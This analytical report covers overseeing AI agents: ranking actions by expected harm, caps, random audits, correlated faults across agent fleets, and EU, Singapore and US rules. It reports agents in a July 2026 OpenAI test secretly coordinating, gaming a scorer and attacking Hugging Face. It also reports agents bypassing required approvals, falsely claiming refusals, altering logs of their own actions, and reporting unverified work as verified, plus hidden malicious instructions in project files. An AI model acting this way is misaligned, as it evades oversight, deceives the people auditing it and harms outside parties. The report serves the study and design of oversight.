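The cap can also fail if a thief who receives the first $1,000 sends a false confirmation, because the company would then release the other $49,000. If this happened with one wrong payment in 50, the expected harm would roughly double, to $158. Companies therefore need to test preventive measures just as they test reviewers, although they can test a cap by trying to exceed it.

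### Why concentration makes prevention cheaper

The cap affects only eight actions out of 1,000 and removes 97% of the total expected harm. If routine errors cost $500 each, the cap removes only 44% of the harm. To reduce the rest by prevention, the company would have to restrict routine actions, which make up nearly all of the agent's work.

The effect of restricting a capability depends on how much work relies on it, which counting actions can underestimate. The agent in the example may carry out most of its 992 routine actions, such as reading invoices, to make the eight payments. If it can't pay, a person has to finish each of those jobs.

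That may still be worthwhile. Suppose a person takes five minutes to make a payment, at a cost of $5, and sends one payment in 1,000 to the wrong account. Each payment then costs $55, including $50 of expected harm. If the agent makes the payment and a person reviews it, the cost is $102, including $100 of expected harm. But if the person makes as many mistakes as the agent, paying by hand costs $505, and the company would do better to keep the agent and the reviewer. The cap costs less than any of these, at $10 of expected harm per payment plus the work of handling confirmations.

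### What if the riskiest capability is the most useful one?

Payments are easy to separate from other work, but running code isn't. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shell command or piece of code can replace many clicks and keystrokes. This often makes agents more efficient and their actions easier to log, but each mistake can do more damage. A coding agent can use the same tool to run a test and to delete a database. Taking the tool away would remove most of the risk, but also most of the agent's usefulness.

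Strict limits can also backfire. Clinton warns that employees whose requests are turned down will connect agents to company systems without telling the security team, which then has no logs and usually no way to switch the agents off.

Developers can let an agent run code but restrict what that code can reach. Clinton reports that by July 2026 an internal agent wrote more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff and agents submitted for review. The agent works on temporary machines, separate from the company's live keys and accounts, and a person reviews the code before it is accepted. Most of the Codex actions that OpenAI sampled also stayed inside the sandbox. These figures show that an agent can do a great deal of coding without access to live systems, but both companies were describing their own products, and neither measured how much damage the isolation prevented.

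Companies can also put the restriction at the point where the damage would occur. Railway's 48-hour delay applies to any agent, script or person that deletes data through its API, and it doesn't limit what code an agent can run. A spending limit at the bank works the same way. These restrictions are particularly useful when a company can't predict how an agent might cause the damage, but the bank or hosting company has to offer them.

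Neither reply covers work that must be done on a live system, such as repairing a service during an outage. An agent with read-only access can investigate and prepare a fix for a person to release, as Anthropic's did, but customers have to wait for that person. If an outage costs $10,000 an hour and the wait adds 30 minutes, restricting the agent to read-only access costs $5,000 per outage. If direct access carries a 1% chance of destroying data during each outage, and waiting for a person removes that risk, the restriction saves money on average when the data are worth more than $500,000.

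## What does ranking single actions miss, and how can the unreviewed ones be checked?

Reviewing or capping the eight payments in the 1,000-action example works because each payment carries its own risk. Other harm is harder to trace to one action. Two steps that are harmless alone may do damage together, an early mistake may show up much later, many agents may share a fault, and an ordinary tool may be dangerous in one particular setting. Ranking single actions tends to leave such harm among the actions nobody reviews, so companies also need a way to check those.

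### Harmless steps that combine into harm

Suppose a colleague asks an agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page says the session is in a hot tub at 40°C. Another says Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C. Neither page is alarming by itself, but the booking could harm her. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 tasks like this, where the request and every page are harmless separately and dangerous only in combination.

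They also checked that no single page revealed the danger. A language model could separate harmful versions of the tasks from harmless ones almost perfectly when it saw all the pages, but not at all when it saw only the client's page or only the session's page. People who saw single pages flagged about 1% of those from harmful versions and 2% of those from harmless ones. A reviewer who sees only the proposed booking likewise can't tell whether it is harmful, however carefully they read it.

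The agents often didn't use information they had. Ten configurations of general-purpose models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3, carried out the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, although they had opened the page with the decisive information in nearly all of them. When the user's request stated the conflict in one sentence, the rate fell to between 1.1% and 22%. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1-sol carried out the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs, but three of their five configurations completed only 24% to 66% of the harmless versions of the tasks.

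Harm of this kind doesn't fit in a ranking of single actions, because a pair of actions causes the loss. The 992 routine actions in the example form 491,536 pairs. If one pair in 100 million caused a $50,000 loss, the expected harm from pairs would be about $246 per batch, five times as much as from the routine errors. Nobody can review half a million pairs, but simple rules can narrow them down. For example, a company could treat any outgoing message as high-impact once the agent has read customer records in the same session. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a system that enforces such rules, found single calls fairly easy to authorise and combinations much harder. Without its rules on where data comes from and where it goes, the system still judged single calls correctly but let harmful combinations through.

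*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often harm takes several steps. It tested 13 models on 716 coding tasks with built-in hazards, such as malicious instructions hidden in project files. Excluding runs where the agent failed at the task, an average of 74% of runs did harm, and 21% did harm through several coordinated steps. The multi-step rate ranged from 5.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 37.6% for DeepSeek-R1. So more than two-thirds of the harmful runs in these tests did not depend on a combination of steps, and a check on single actions could in principle have caught them. The tasks were designed to be hazardous, so neither rate applies to ordinary work.

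### Errors that start early

An action can also be dangerous because of what the agent does with its result. Suppose the agent in the example copies all eight account numbers from one supplier list, and the payments go wrong only if it misreads the list. There is a 1% chance of this, and it would make all eight payments fail, losing $400,000. The expected harm is still $4,000, but it now comes from reading a file, which most rankings would place at the bottom. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors in the agent's copy of the list averts $3,200 of expected harm with one $2 check. Checking all eight payments would avert the same amount but cost $16. A reviewer who only compares each payment with the agent's copy would miss the error, because both contain the same wrong account numbers.

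In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied where such errors begin, using 95 failed runs by teams of agents from two public collections. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions. For each run, a separate instance of Claude read the whole log and recorded the earliest error that led to the failure, the step where the failure became visible, and any evidence in between that contradicted the error.

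In the runs from the larger collection, the typical error entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap before it became visible was 67% of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 60 of those 68, no agent acted on it. For example, one agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that kept the false belief.

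These findings need some caution because Wang and colleagues did not have people check a sample of Claude's records, though in 59% of the runs with human labels, Claude placed the error within one step of where people had placed the decisive mistake. The study also covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often successful runs contain similar warning signs, which would cause false alarms. Many of the runs were short, and none changed an outside system, so the results show how errors spread through a task but not how much damage they do.

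*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with human labels, found a similar pattern in 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Two people checked each run. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. By about step 12, half of the runs had reached a point from which the agent never recovered, but it took until about step 16 for half to show any outward sign of failure. A reviewer who waits for such a sign will often be too late. The models in this study date from 2025, and newer ones may recover more often.

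### One fault in many agents

A company may run hundreds of agents on the same model. Reid and colleagues point out that one flaw can then appear identically in every copy, which has no real parallel among human employees. This doesn't change each action's expected harm, and so doesn't change the ranking, but it makes the losses happen together.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that a larger fleet does not dilute this risk. In their model, a shared fault such as a bad model update occurs with probability p and costs each agent M on average. All other losses are independent and average μ per agent. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average loss per agent approaches

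M × p / (1 − τ) + μ,

where τ is the level, such as 0.95 for the worst 5% of days. The formula holds if p is no larger than 1 − τ and the independent losses have finite variance, which heavy-tailed losses may not have.

Suppose 1,000 agents each run one batch of the example per day. If their errors are independent, high and low losses largely average out across agents, and the average loss on the worst 5% of days is about $5,000 per agent. If instead the payments go wrong only because of a shared fault, which occurs on 1% of days and misdirects all eight payments of every agent, the expected loss is still about $4,050 per agent per day. But the average loss on the worst 5% of days is about $80,000 per agent ($400,000 × 0.01 / 0.05 + $49.60), and adding more agents does not reduce it.

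Using several different models should help, but perhaps not much. If the errors of ten agents have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about 10 / (1 + 9ρ) independent agents. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between forecasts by copies of the same model, so ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Across models from four families, the correlation was 0.40, so ten are worth about 2.2.

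Other studies differ on whether the provider matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company share more errors. In the simulated markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more alike in their errors than two weak models from the same company. Both studies found that larger or more capable models share more errors. None of these studies looked at wrong payments or deletions, where a shared fault may lie in a tool or a data file instead of the model.

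Faults can also spread from agent to agent. In a second result, Nagaraj and Lee assume that agents are linked at random and that a compromised agent passes the problem along each link with a fixed probability. The outcome depends on β, the average number of links per agent times that probability. If each agent has ten links and the probability is 8%, β is 0.8 and a problem that starts in one agent reaches about five on average, counting the first. At 15%, β is 1.5, and the problem can reach a share S of all agents, where

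S = 1 − e^(−βS).

This gives 58% of the fleet. Dividing the agents into five unconnected groups would cap the damage from one starting point at about 12%. Real agents are not linked at random, so the exact figures matter less than the sharp change at β = 1. A company could push β past 1 by connecting its agents a little more closely, even if no single agent acts differently.

### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

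The clearest case of agents doing harm together comes from a July 2026 test in which OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, intending to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

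Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they worked together on ways to trick the automated scorer. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, concludes that the agents' main aim in the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others. METR judges that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

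The agents also divided up the work. While it was active, one agent sent about 10% of all assignments between agents, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. When the attack began to grow quickly, 533 agents had already been in contact for some hours, and over 90% of them soon joined it.

Checking single actions could have helped here. Breaking into another company's systems is a high-impact action in any ranking, and the agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. But much of the earlier activity consisted of questions, shared notes and small experiments. A reviewer who read one agent's log might have objected to the agent's attempts to cheat on a test without learning that hundreds of other agents were working on the same project, or how far they had got.

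METR's account also has limits. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove confidential details. They had about 1,300 very long logs and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Because the incident happened during a test, it can't show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

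### Tools whose risk depends on their use

An action's risk can depend on its setting, as with the tests that erased a live database. Hu and colleagues built one group of tasks in which the user's request was reasonable but the project's files contained a warning against carrying it out directly. The agents did harm in 82.5% of these runs, again excluding those where they failed at the task. When there was no attacker or warning and the danger came only from the agent's own choice of method, they did harm in 68.3% of runs.

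Even a careful label for a tool can be wrong for a particular use. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models on 20 office-software tasks and compared the database before and after each run. In one task, the agent has to wait for a board to approve a change to an IT system. The tool for updating the change request counts as reversible, because anyone can set the field back. But if an agent uses the tool to bypass the board's approval, resetting the field doesn't undo that. Agents from all six model families in the study bypassed the board in at least some runs.

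Ranking tools together with their settings helps only if someone thinks of the settings that matter. Any they miss stay at the bottom of the list.

### What a wrong ranking costs

Suppose a company misclassifies two of the eight payments in the example as routine, perhaps because the agent makes them through a general-purpose browser tool. Nobody reviews those two payments, which carry $1,000 of expected harm, twenty times as much as all 992 routine actions combined. A reviewer who checks the other six and catches 80% of the errors lets through $600 of expected harm, so improving the ranking would do more good than improving the reviewer.

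If the company makes the opposite error and mistakes a routine action for a payment, it wastes only a $2 review. Reviewing a real payment averts $400 of expected harm, so an action of uncertain rank is worth reviewing if the chance that it is as dangerous as a payment is more than about 1 in 200.

A wrong ranking can also go unnoticed, because a low rank leads to lighter supervision, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank, and the company then collects less of the evidence that would reveal the error. The usual solution is to audit a random sample of the unreviewed actions.

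### How much can a random audit show?

In 100 batches of the example, the agent carries out 99,200 routine actions that nobody reviews. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 of them at random and finds none that did serious harm, leaving aside the usual $5 errors. If the true share of harmful actions is p, the probability of n clean audits in a row is

(1 − p)^n.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. For small p, it is close to 3/n (the rule of three). With 1,000 clean audits, the bound is about 0.3%, so there could still be about 298 harmful actions among the 99,200. These would cost $29,800 at $100 each, or $14.9 million at $50,000 each. Auditors can't distinguish these cases, because they found no harmful actions whose cost they could measure.

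The same formula gives the number of audits needed for a stricter bound. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) uses it to plan tests of AI research agents, where 90 clean runs rule out a 5% rate with 99% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 clean audits. The agent in the example would need over 300 batches to produce that many routine actions, and auditing them at $2 each would cost $600,000.

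Dividing the actions into groups lets an audit reveal more about each group, but leaves fewer audits for each one. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to AI agents, samples at random within each group and combines the results into bounds that hold for all the groups at once. If an auditor splits 1,000 audits evenly between ten large groups and finds nothing, the bound for each group taken alone is about 3%. For all ten bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each must be about 5%.

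All of these figures assume that the auditor recognises harm. If an auditor notices only half of the harmful actions, the audits are effectively reduced to 500 and the bound doubles to 0.6%. The records may also be wrong. In one model family that Khurdi tested, the agent sometimes made the forbidden change while saying it had refused, so an auditor who read only the log would have counted those runs as safe. METR found that agents had altered small parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the logs it examined. Where possible, auditors should therefore check the bank statement or the database itself.

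### Checking the rank instead of the outcome

Audits are much better at finding errors in the ranking than at finding disasters. Suppose the company again mistakes two payments in every batch for routine actions. After 100 batches, the unreviewed actions include 200 payments, of which about two have gone wrong. An audit of 1,000 actions has only about a 2% chance of including a failed payment, but an 87% chance of including at least one of the 200. To recognize the ranking error, the auditor must ask how much each action could have cost, not just whether it went wrong. One misranked payment is enough to show that the ranking needs correcting, even if the money reached the right account.

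Audits also work well for common, small harms. In the example, auditing 1,000 routine actions would turn up about ten $5 errors, from which the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that the true error rate is between about 0.5% and 1.8%. If the errors cost $500 each instead, the auditor could easily tell from ten cases, and the company would know that routine actions deserve more attention.

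Both kinds of question can miss a rare disaster. Suppose that one unreviewed action in 100,000 causes a $5 million loss, through a combination of circumstances that looks unremarkable in the log. That adds $50 of expected harm per action, 1,000 times the five cents in the ranking. An audit of 1,000 actions would still include no such action 99% of the time. To reduce this risk, the company has to limit what the agent can access, since no affordable number of audits will show that the risk is absent.

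### Sampling some actions more often than others

Auditors can sample some actions at a higher rate than others. Suppose that 2,000 of the 99,200 unreviewed actions involved money or outside contacts. A simple random sample of 1,000 would include only about 20 of them, and if none of those were harmful, the group could still contain up to about 280 harmful actions. If the auditor instead samples 500 actions from this group and 500 from the other 97,200, and finds no harmful ones, that upper bound falls to about ten. However, the upper bound on the share of harmful actions in the larger group doubles, from 0.3% to 0.6%.

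To estimate the total number of harmful actions from such a sample, the auditor must weight each finding by one divided by its chance of selection. An action in the small group has a one in four chance of selection, so each harmful action found there counts as four. Each one found in the large group counts as about 194. If the auditor finds five harmful actions in the small group and one in the large group, the estimate is 5 × 4 + 1 × 194 = 214. If the auditor ignored the weights and simply scaled up six findings in 1,000, the estimate would be 595, nearly three times as many.

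The weighted estimate is right on average, but a single finding can change it greatly. If the one harmful action in the large group were a misranked payment that lost $50,000, it would add $9.7 million to the estimated losses. If the auditor had picked a different action, the payment would have added nothing. So weighting works best when the ranking is roughly right, and worst for the misranked actions that the audit most needs to find. Every action must also have some chance of selection. If the auditor never samples file edits, the estimate will leave out any harm they do, whatever the weights.

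Financial auditors use a version of this method called monetary-unit sampling, which samples dollars instead of invoices. With $1 million of invoices and 100 checks, the auditor starts at a random point, picks every 10,000th dollar and examines the invoice that contains it. A $100 invoice has a 1% chance of selection, and an invoice of $10,000 or more is certain to be selected. If the auditor finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% of the dollars, so the books overstate the total by at most about $30,000.

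An auditor of agents could sample dollars of possible loss in the same way. A batch in the example has $404,960 at stake, including $400,000 from the payments. Picking every 10,000th dollar would select all eight payments in every batch and one routine action in about half of the batches.

Monetary-unit sampling is better at finding overstated amounts than understated ones, because an invoice recorded at zero can never be selected. A $50,000 payment ranked as a $5 action is understated in the same way. It is no more likely to be selected than a file edit, although it puts 10,000 times as much at risk. The auditor can partly avoid this by measuring size independently of the ranking, for example by the amount transferred, the number of recipients or the number of records changed. A $50,000 transfer through a browser tool would then stand out however the company had ranked the tool.

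### Reviewing whole sessions and watching for change

Harm that builds up over several steps is easier to see in a whole session than in a single action. In Wang and colleagues' study, Claude judged from finished logs that an independent reviewer who read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught 74% of the failures, but nobody reran the tasks with such a reviewer. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports that adding up suspicious signs across a run raised detection from 61.7% to 81.5% and false alarms from 7.4% to 11.8%. At the higher false alarm rate, 1,000 harmless sessions would produce 118 false alarms, which is too many for people to handle unless the sessions have already been preselected.

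Reading whole sessions also gives a smaller sample for the same effort. Ten sessions of 100 actions take about as long to read as 1,000 separate actions, but even if all ten are clean, as many as 26% of all sessions could still be harmful. A company might therefore audit single actions to check the ranking, and read a smaller number of whole sessions to look for combinations of actions it hadn't thought of. Neither method would reliably reveal a project spread over hundreds of agents. That requires comparing sessions with each other, which METR could do only after the fact and with about $400,000 worth of computing.

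Changes in how agents use their tools are easier to monitor, because a program can count each use. Suppose an agent usually runs about 20 database commands a day. If the number varies only by chance, it will exceed 35 on fewer than one day in 1,000, so a day with 40 should be checked. The cause may be harmless, such as a new customer, and a slow increase may never trigger an alert. The counts also have to be frequent. A weekly report could easily have missed the whole build-up to the attack in the OpenAI incident, where more than 50 agents were in contact within a few hours of the first message and the attack was under way less than three days later.

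When a company rechecks its ranking for a new model, it needs to run each test more than once. Khurdi found no task on which a model did damage every time. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did damage on only one of the 20 tasks, in about 16% of that task's runs. A single run would miss the damage about 84% of the time, and the company would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

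## What do laws and official guidance ask for?

Rules on AI oversight can apply to a whole system, a type of use or a single action. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by type of use, then requires oversight of the whole system. Singapore's guidance for agents advises companies to choose which actions need a person's approval. Singapore's approach is closer to ranking actions by expected harm but, unlike the AI Act, it is not legally binding.

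### Article 14 of the AI Act

A system can be high-risk under the Act because it is part of a regulated product or because people use it in a sensitive field. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. Assessing whether a person is creditworthy also counts as a high-risk use, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

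Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output and remain aware that people tend to trust automated output too much. They must also be able to override or reverse its output and stop the system safely.

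Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider may plan closer supervision for an agent's payments than for its file searches, but it doesn't have to rank the agent's actions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the Act has separate requirements on matters such as risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity. Oversight is particularly for the risks that remain after those requirements are met.

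One paragraph of Article 14 does apply to a single kind of action. When a remote biometric identification system (for example, one that recognises faces in a crowd) reports a match, nobody may act on it until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A wrong match in policing could lead to a wrongful arrest, so the strictness of the rule doesn't depend only on how much harm a mistake could cause.

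Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their field of use, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in regulated products.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the official standards can presume it meets the corresponding requirements. But the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

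The high-risk rules don't apply to systems already on the market before the new dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If replacing an agent's underlying model doesn't count as a significant change, a company could launch an agent in November 2027 and upgrade its model for years without Article 14 ever applying.

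### Singapore's framework and the Singapore Consensus

IMDA's framework for agents, updated in May 2026, recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that oversight still works. It also advises companies to judge an agent's possible impact by factors such as its access to sensitive data, whether it can change data or only read it, and how easily its actions can be undone. Whether an action can be undone can depend on the law as well as the software. For instance, an agent may be able to delete the record of a sale, but the company may still have to honour the contract.

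The framework includes a case study of Dayos, a company that replaced its IT helpdesk software with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the requests into three tiers:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer; a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
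| 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

This is a practical example of matching oversight to impact, but the first tier may be riskier than the case study suggests. According to the case study, errors there do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. But an attacker who obtains a password reset can copy confidential data before anyone restores the account. Requiring the user to confirm the agent's proposed fix doesn't help if the user is the attacker. The tiers can also be hard to tell apart. A request for access to the payroll system could count as an access request, which the agent handles alone, or as a change to permissions, which it must not make. The case study doesn't report how often the agent put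 a request in the wrong tier.

The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The principle on human oversight ties intervention to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It quotes four triggers for approval from IMDA's framework: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set. The trigger for unusual behaviour could catch some actions that a fixed list misses, such as a sudden run of 200 refunds in an hour.

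The Consensus also recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. This makes sense for frequent actions, but it is risky for rare actions whose errors do serious harm, because a short record without errors is weak evidence of reliability. In the 1,000-action example, reviewing a payment is worthwhile unless the error rate is below one in 20,000. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 payments without an error.

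More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the Consensus, but its agreement with other sources is weaker evidence than it may seem. IMDA helped run the project, and the contributors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which all sell agents or the models behind them. Bengio and colleagues describe their report as a scientific consensus, not a policy document, so it doesn't bind anyone.

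### US guidance for brokerage firms

In its December 2025 annual oversight report, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, listed AI agents acting without human validation and approval as a risk. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a person in the loop. The report creates no new legal requirements and doesn't specify which transactions need a checkpoint, so each firm has to decide that under the existing rules on supervision.

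### One agent under each regime

Suppose an online shop has an agent that drafts letters to customers, issues refunds and closes accounts. The agent probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 14 wouldn't require human oversight of any of these actions, even if the agent closed thousands of accounts by mistake. Other EU law, such as the data-protection rules on fully automated decisions, might still apply.

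If the company is a lender and the same system also assesses customers' creditworthiness, the system is likely to be high-risk. Article 14 would then cover everything it does, including the letters. The lender might be able to narrow this coverage by using a separate system for correspondence.

| Action | Article 14, if the system is high-risk | Singapore's guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft a letter | People can correct or discard it | No approval for the draft, but perhaps for sending it |
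| Issue a refund | People can override it or stop the agent | Approval above an amount that the company sets |
| Close an account | People can override or reverse it | Approval before the agent closes it, if the closure is high-stakes or hard to undo |

Article 14 would let the lender's agent close accounts without asking first, provided that the people overseeing it could intervene effectively and the oversight was proportionate to the risk. Under Singapore's guidance, a shop or a lender would probably add a checkpoint before each closure, but ignoring the guidance would not in itself be illegal. A US brokerage with the same agent would have to choose its own checkpoints. It might well require approval for closures and large refunds, but FINRA's report doesn't specify approval for either.

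### Should the law require approvals?

Anthropic argues that it is too early for rules that prescribe how people and agents interact. In its view, requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer, and regulators should look at whether people can monitor agents and intervene. Its main evidence is that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic also reports that between August and December 2025, its own staff's interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

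These figures show that the agent became more useful with less supervision, but they don't measure how much harm either style of supervision prevents. They also come mostly from programming. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and review it before release. A customer-service manager can't test an account closure in the same way.

Anthropic also counts an agent's own questions as a form of oversight. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and 11% of its stops are to get approval or confirmation before acting. But Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments, so a regulator could hardly accept these questions in place of an outside check.

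*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), from the research institute Data & Society, argues that companies and policymakers treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the means to supervise. Passi and Singh cite OpenAI's announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, in which the company told users "you're always in control" because the agent asks permission before consequential actions. They say a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. They warn that such users become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they could not have prevented.

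Part of their evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks, like running an analysis or plotting a graph. In some cases an agent appeared to have completed the task, but closer review showed it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. The reviewers were experts whose job was to find such problems, and they had the agent's logs. A customer-service employee with a one-line approval request would probably find fewer. Because the team reviewed the work afterwards instead of approving actions as they happened, the fieldwork shows why oversight is difficult but not how many errors an approval rule would prevent.

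Anthropic and Data & Society agree that adding a person to the process isn't enough. They differ mainly on who should have to do more. Anthropic wants to leave the form of oversight open. Passi and Singh want builders to make agents easier to inspect, and they want companies that use agents to give reviewers enough time, training and authority. They also want points of friction where a user can inspect or stop an agent, which is compatible with requiring approval for selected actions.

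Anthropic's objection is strongest against requiring approval of every action, which neither Article 14 nor Singapore's framework does. Suppose that reviewers in the 1,000-action example caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's paid testers did. Reviewing all 992 routine actions would cost $1,984 and avert less than $7 of harm, while reviewing the eight payments would cost $16 and avert $544. So a short list of required approvals can be worthwhile even if reviewers are inattentive.

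The best argument for making such a list compulsory is that companies don't bear all of the harm their agents cause. Suppose a mistaken account closure costs the bank $50 to fix and the customer $2,000 in missed payments and penalties. If 1% of closures are mistakes and a reviewer catches 80% of them, a $2 review saves the bank an average of 40 cents and the customer $16. A bank that counted only its own losses would skip the review, even though the review prevents eight times as much harm as it costs.

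A fixed rule is also easier to enforce. If an agent closed 10,000 accounts and the bank has records of only 9,990 approvals, an inspector knows that ten closures broke the rule. It is much harder to prove whether somebody was in a position to intervene effectively. The two-person rule for biometric matches has the same advantage, because an inspector can ask for two names for each match.

Required approvals can also make liability clearer. If a named employee has to approve each closure, the company can't easily claim that nobody made the decision. This helps because methods for assigning responsibility for agents' failures are still at an early stage, as Bengio and colleagues note. But the company may blame the employee, as Passi and Singh fear. A law could reduce that risk by making the company liable and allowing the approval record only as evidence of what the employee saw and how much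 time they had.

But a record of an approval doesn't show that anyone examined the action. If the law requires only a record, companies have a reason to make approvals as quick as possible. A fixed list of tools can also become outdated, or miss an agent that closes accounts through a general-purpose browser tool instead of the official one. The law would therefore work better if it defined the effect that needs approval, such as closing a customer's account, instead of naming particular tools.

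All sides have interests in this dispute. Anthropic sells agents, and compulsory approvals would make them slower and less attractive to customers. Data & Society's recommendations on independent review and audit rights would give outside researchers like its own more work and influence. Inspectors benefit from rules they can check by counting, and companies may prefer a cheap approval record to an expensive test of whether their reviewers catch anything.

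### What a regulator would need to see

To check that a company oversees its agents' highest-impact actions most closely, a regulator would first need the company's ranking of actions. The ranking should cover each type of action and its setting, how often the agent takes it, and the estimated loss if it goes wrong, including losses to customers. The regulator should also know who made the estimates and when those estimates last changed. Authorities can partly monitor the tools that developers publish, as Stein did in a trial with the UK's financial authorities, but such monitoring doesn't show how a particular company supervises its agents.

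The regulator should also test whether the required approvals work. IMDA recommends enforcing them through the system around the agent where possible, because an agent may forget or bypass an instruction in its prompt. It also advises companies to attempt forbidden actions before deployment to confirm that the restrictions work. An inspector could do the same, for example by asking the agent to close a test account and checking whether it can do so without approval.

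The next thing to ask for is the miss rate, which should count both the errors the ranking never sends to a reviewer and the errors the reviewer fails to stop. If the ranking sends 80% of wrongful closures to a reviewer, and the reviewer stops 90% of those, 28% still go through. If a company reported only the reviewer's 10% miss rate, the true rate would be almost three times as high. The company can measure the reviewer's miss rate by planting known errors, but it needs a fair number of them. If reviewers stop 45 of 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for their miss rate runs from about 3% to 22%.

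The latest version of IMDA's framework also recommends monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. A low override rate is weak evidence on its own, as is the high approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. Response times can be more informative. If checking a closure properly takes two minutes and most approvals arrive within three seconds, reviewers can't be properly checking most of the closures they approve.

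Finally, the regulator would need the audit results for actions that nobody reviewed, along with the sample size and how the auditor chose the sample. If an audit of 30 unreviewed password resets found no harm, for example, up to about 10% of all unreviewed resets could still be harmful. The company should also report what it changed in response to each audit, since Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found many of the bank's problems but didn't get them fixed.

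The EU's AI Office can collect this kind of evidence. It can order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them, require them to keep records, and appoint independent auditors. But these powers mainly cover systems from companies that also make the underlying model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. If a lender built its agent on another company's model, national authorities would normally be responsible. Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate and doesn't mention audits of unreviewed actions. The European Commission is due to issue guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, and it could use them to ask for both.
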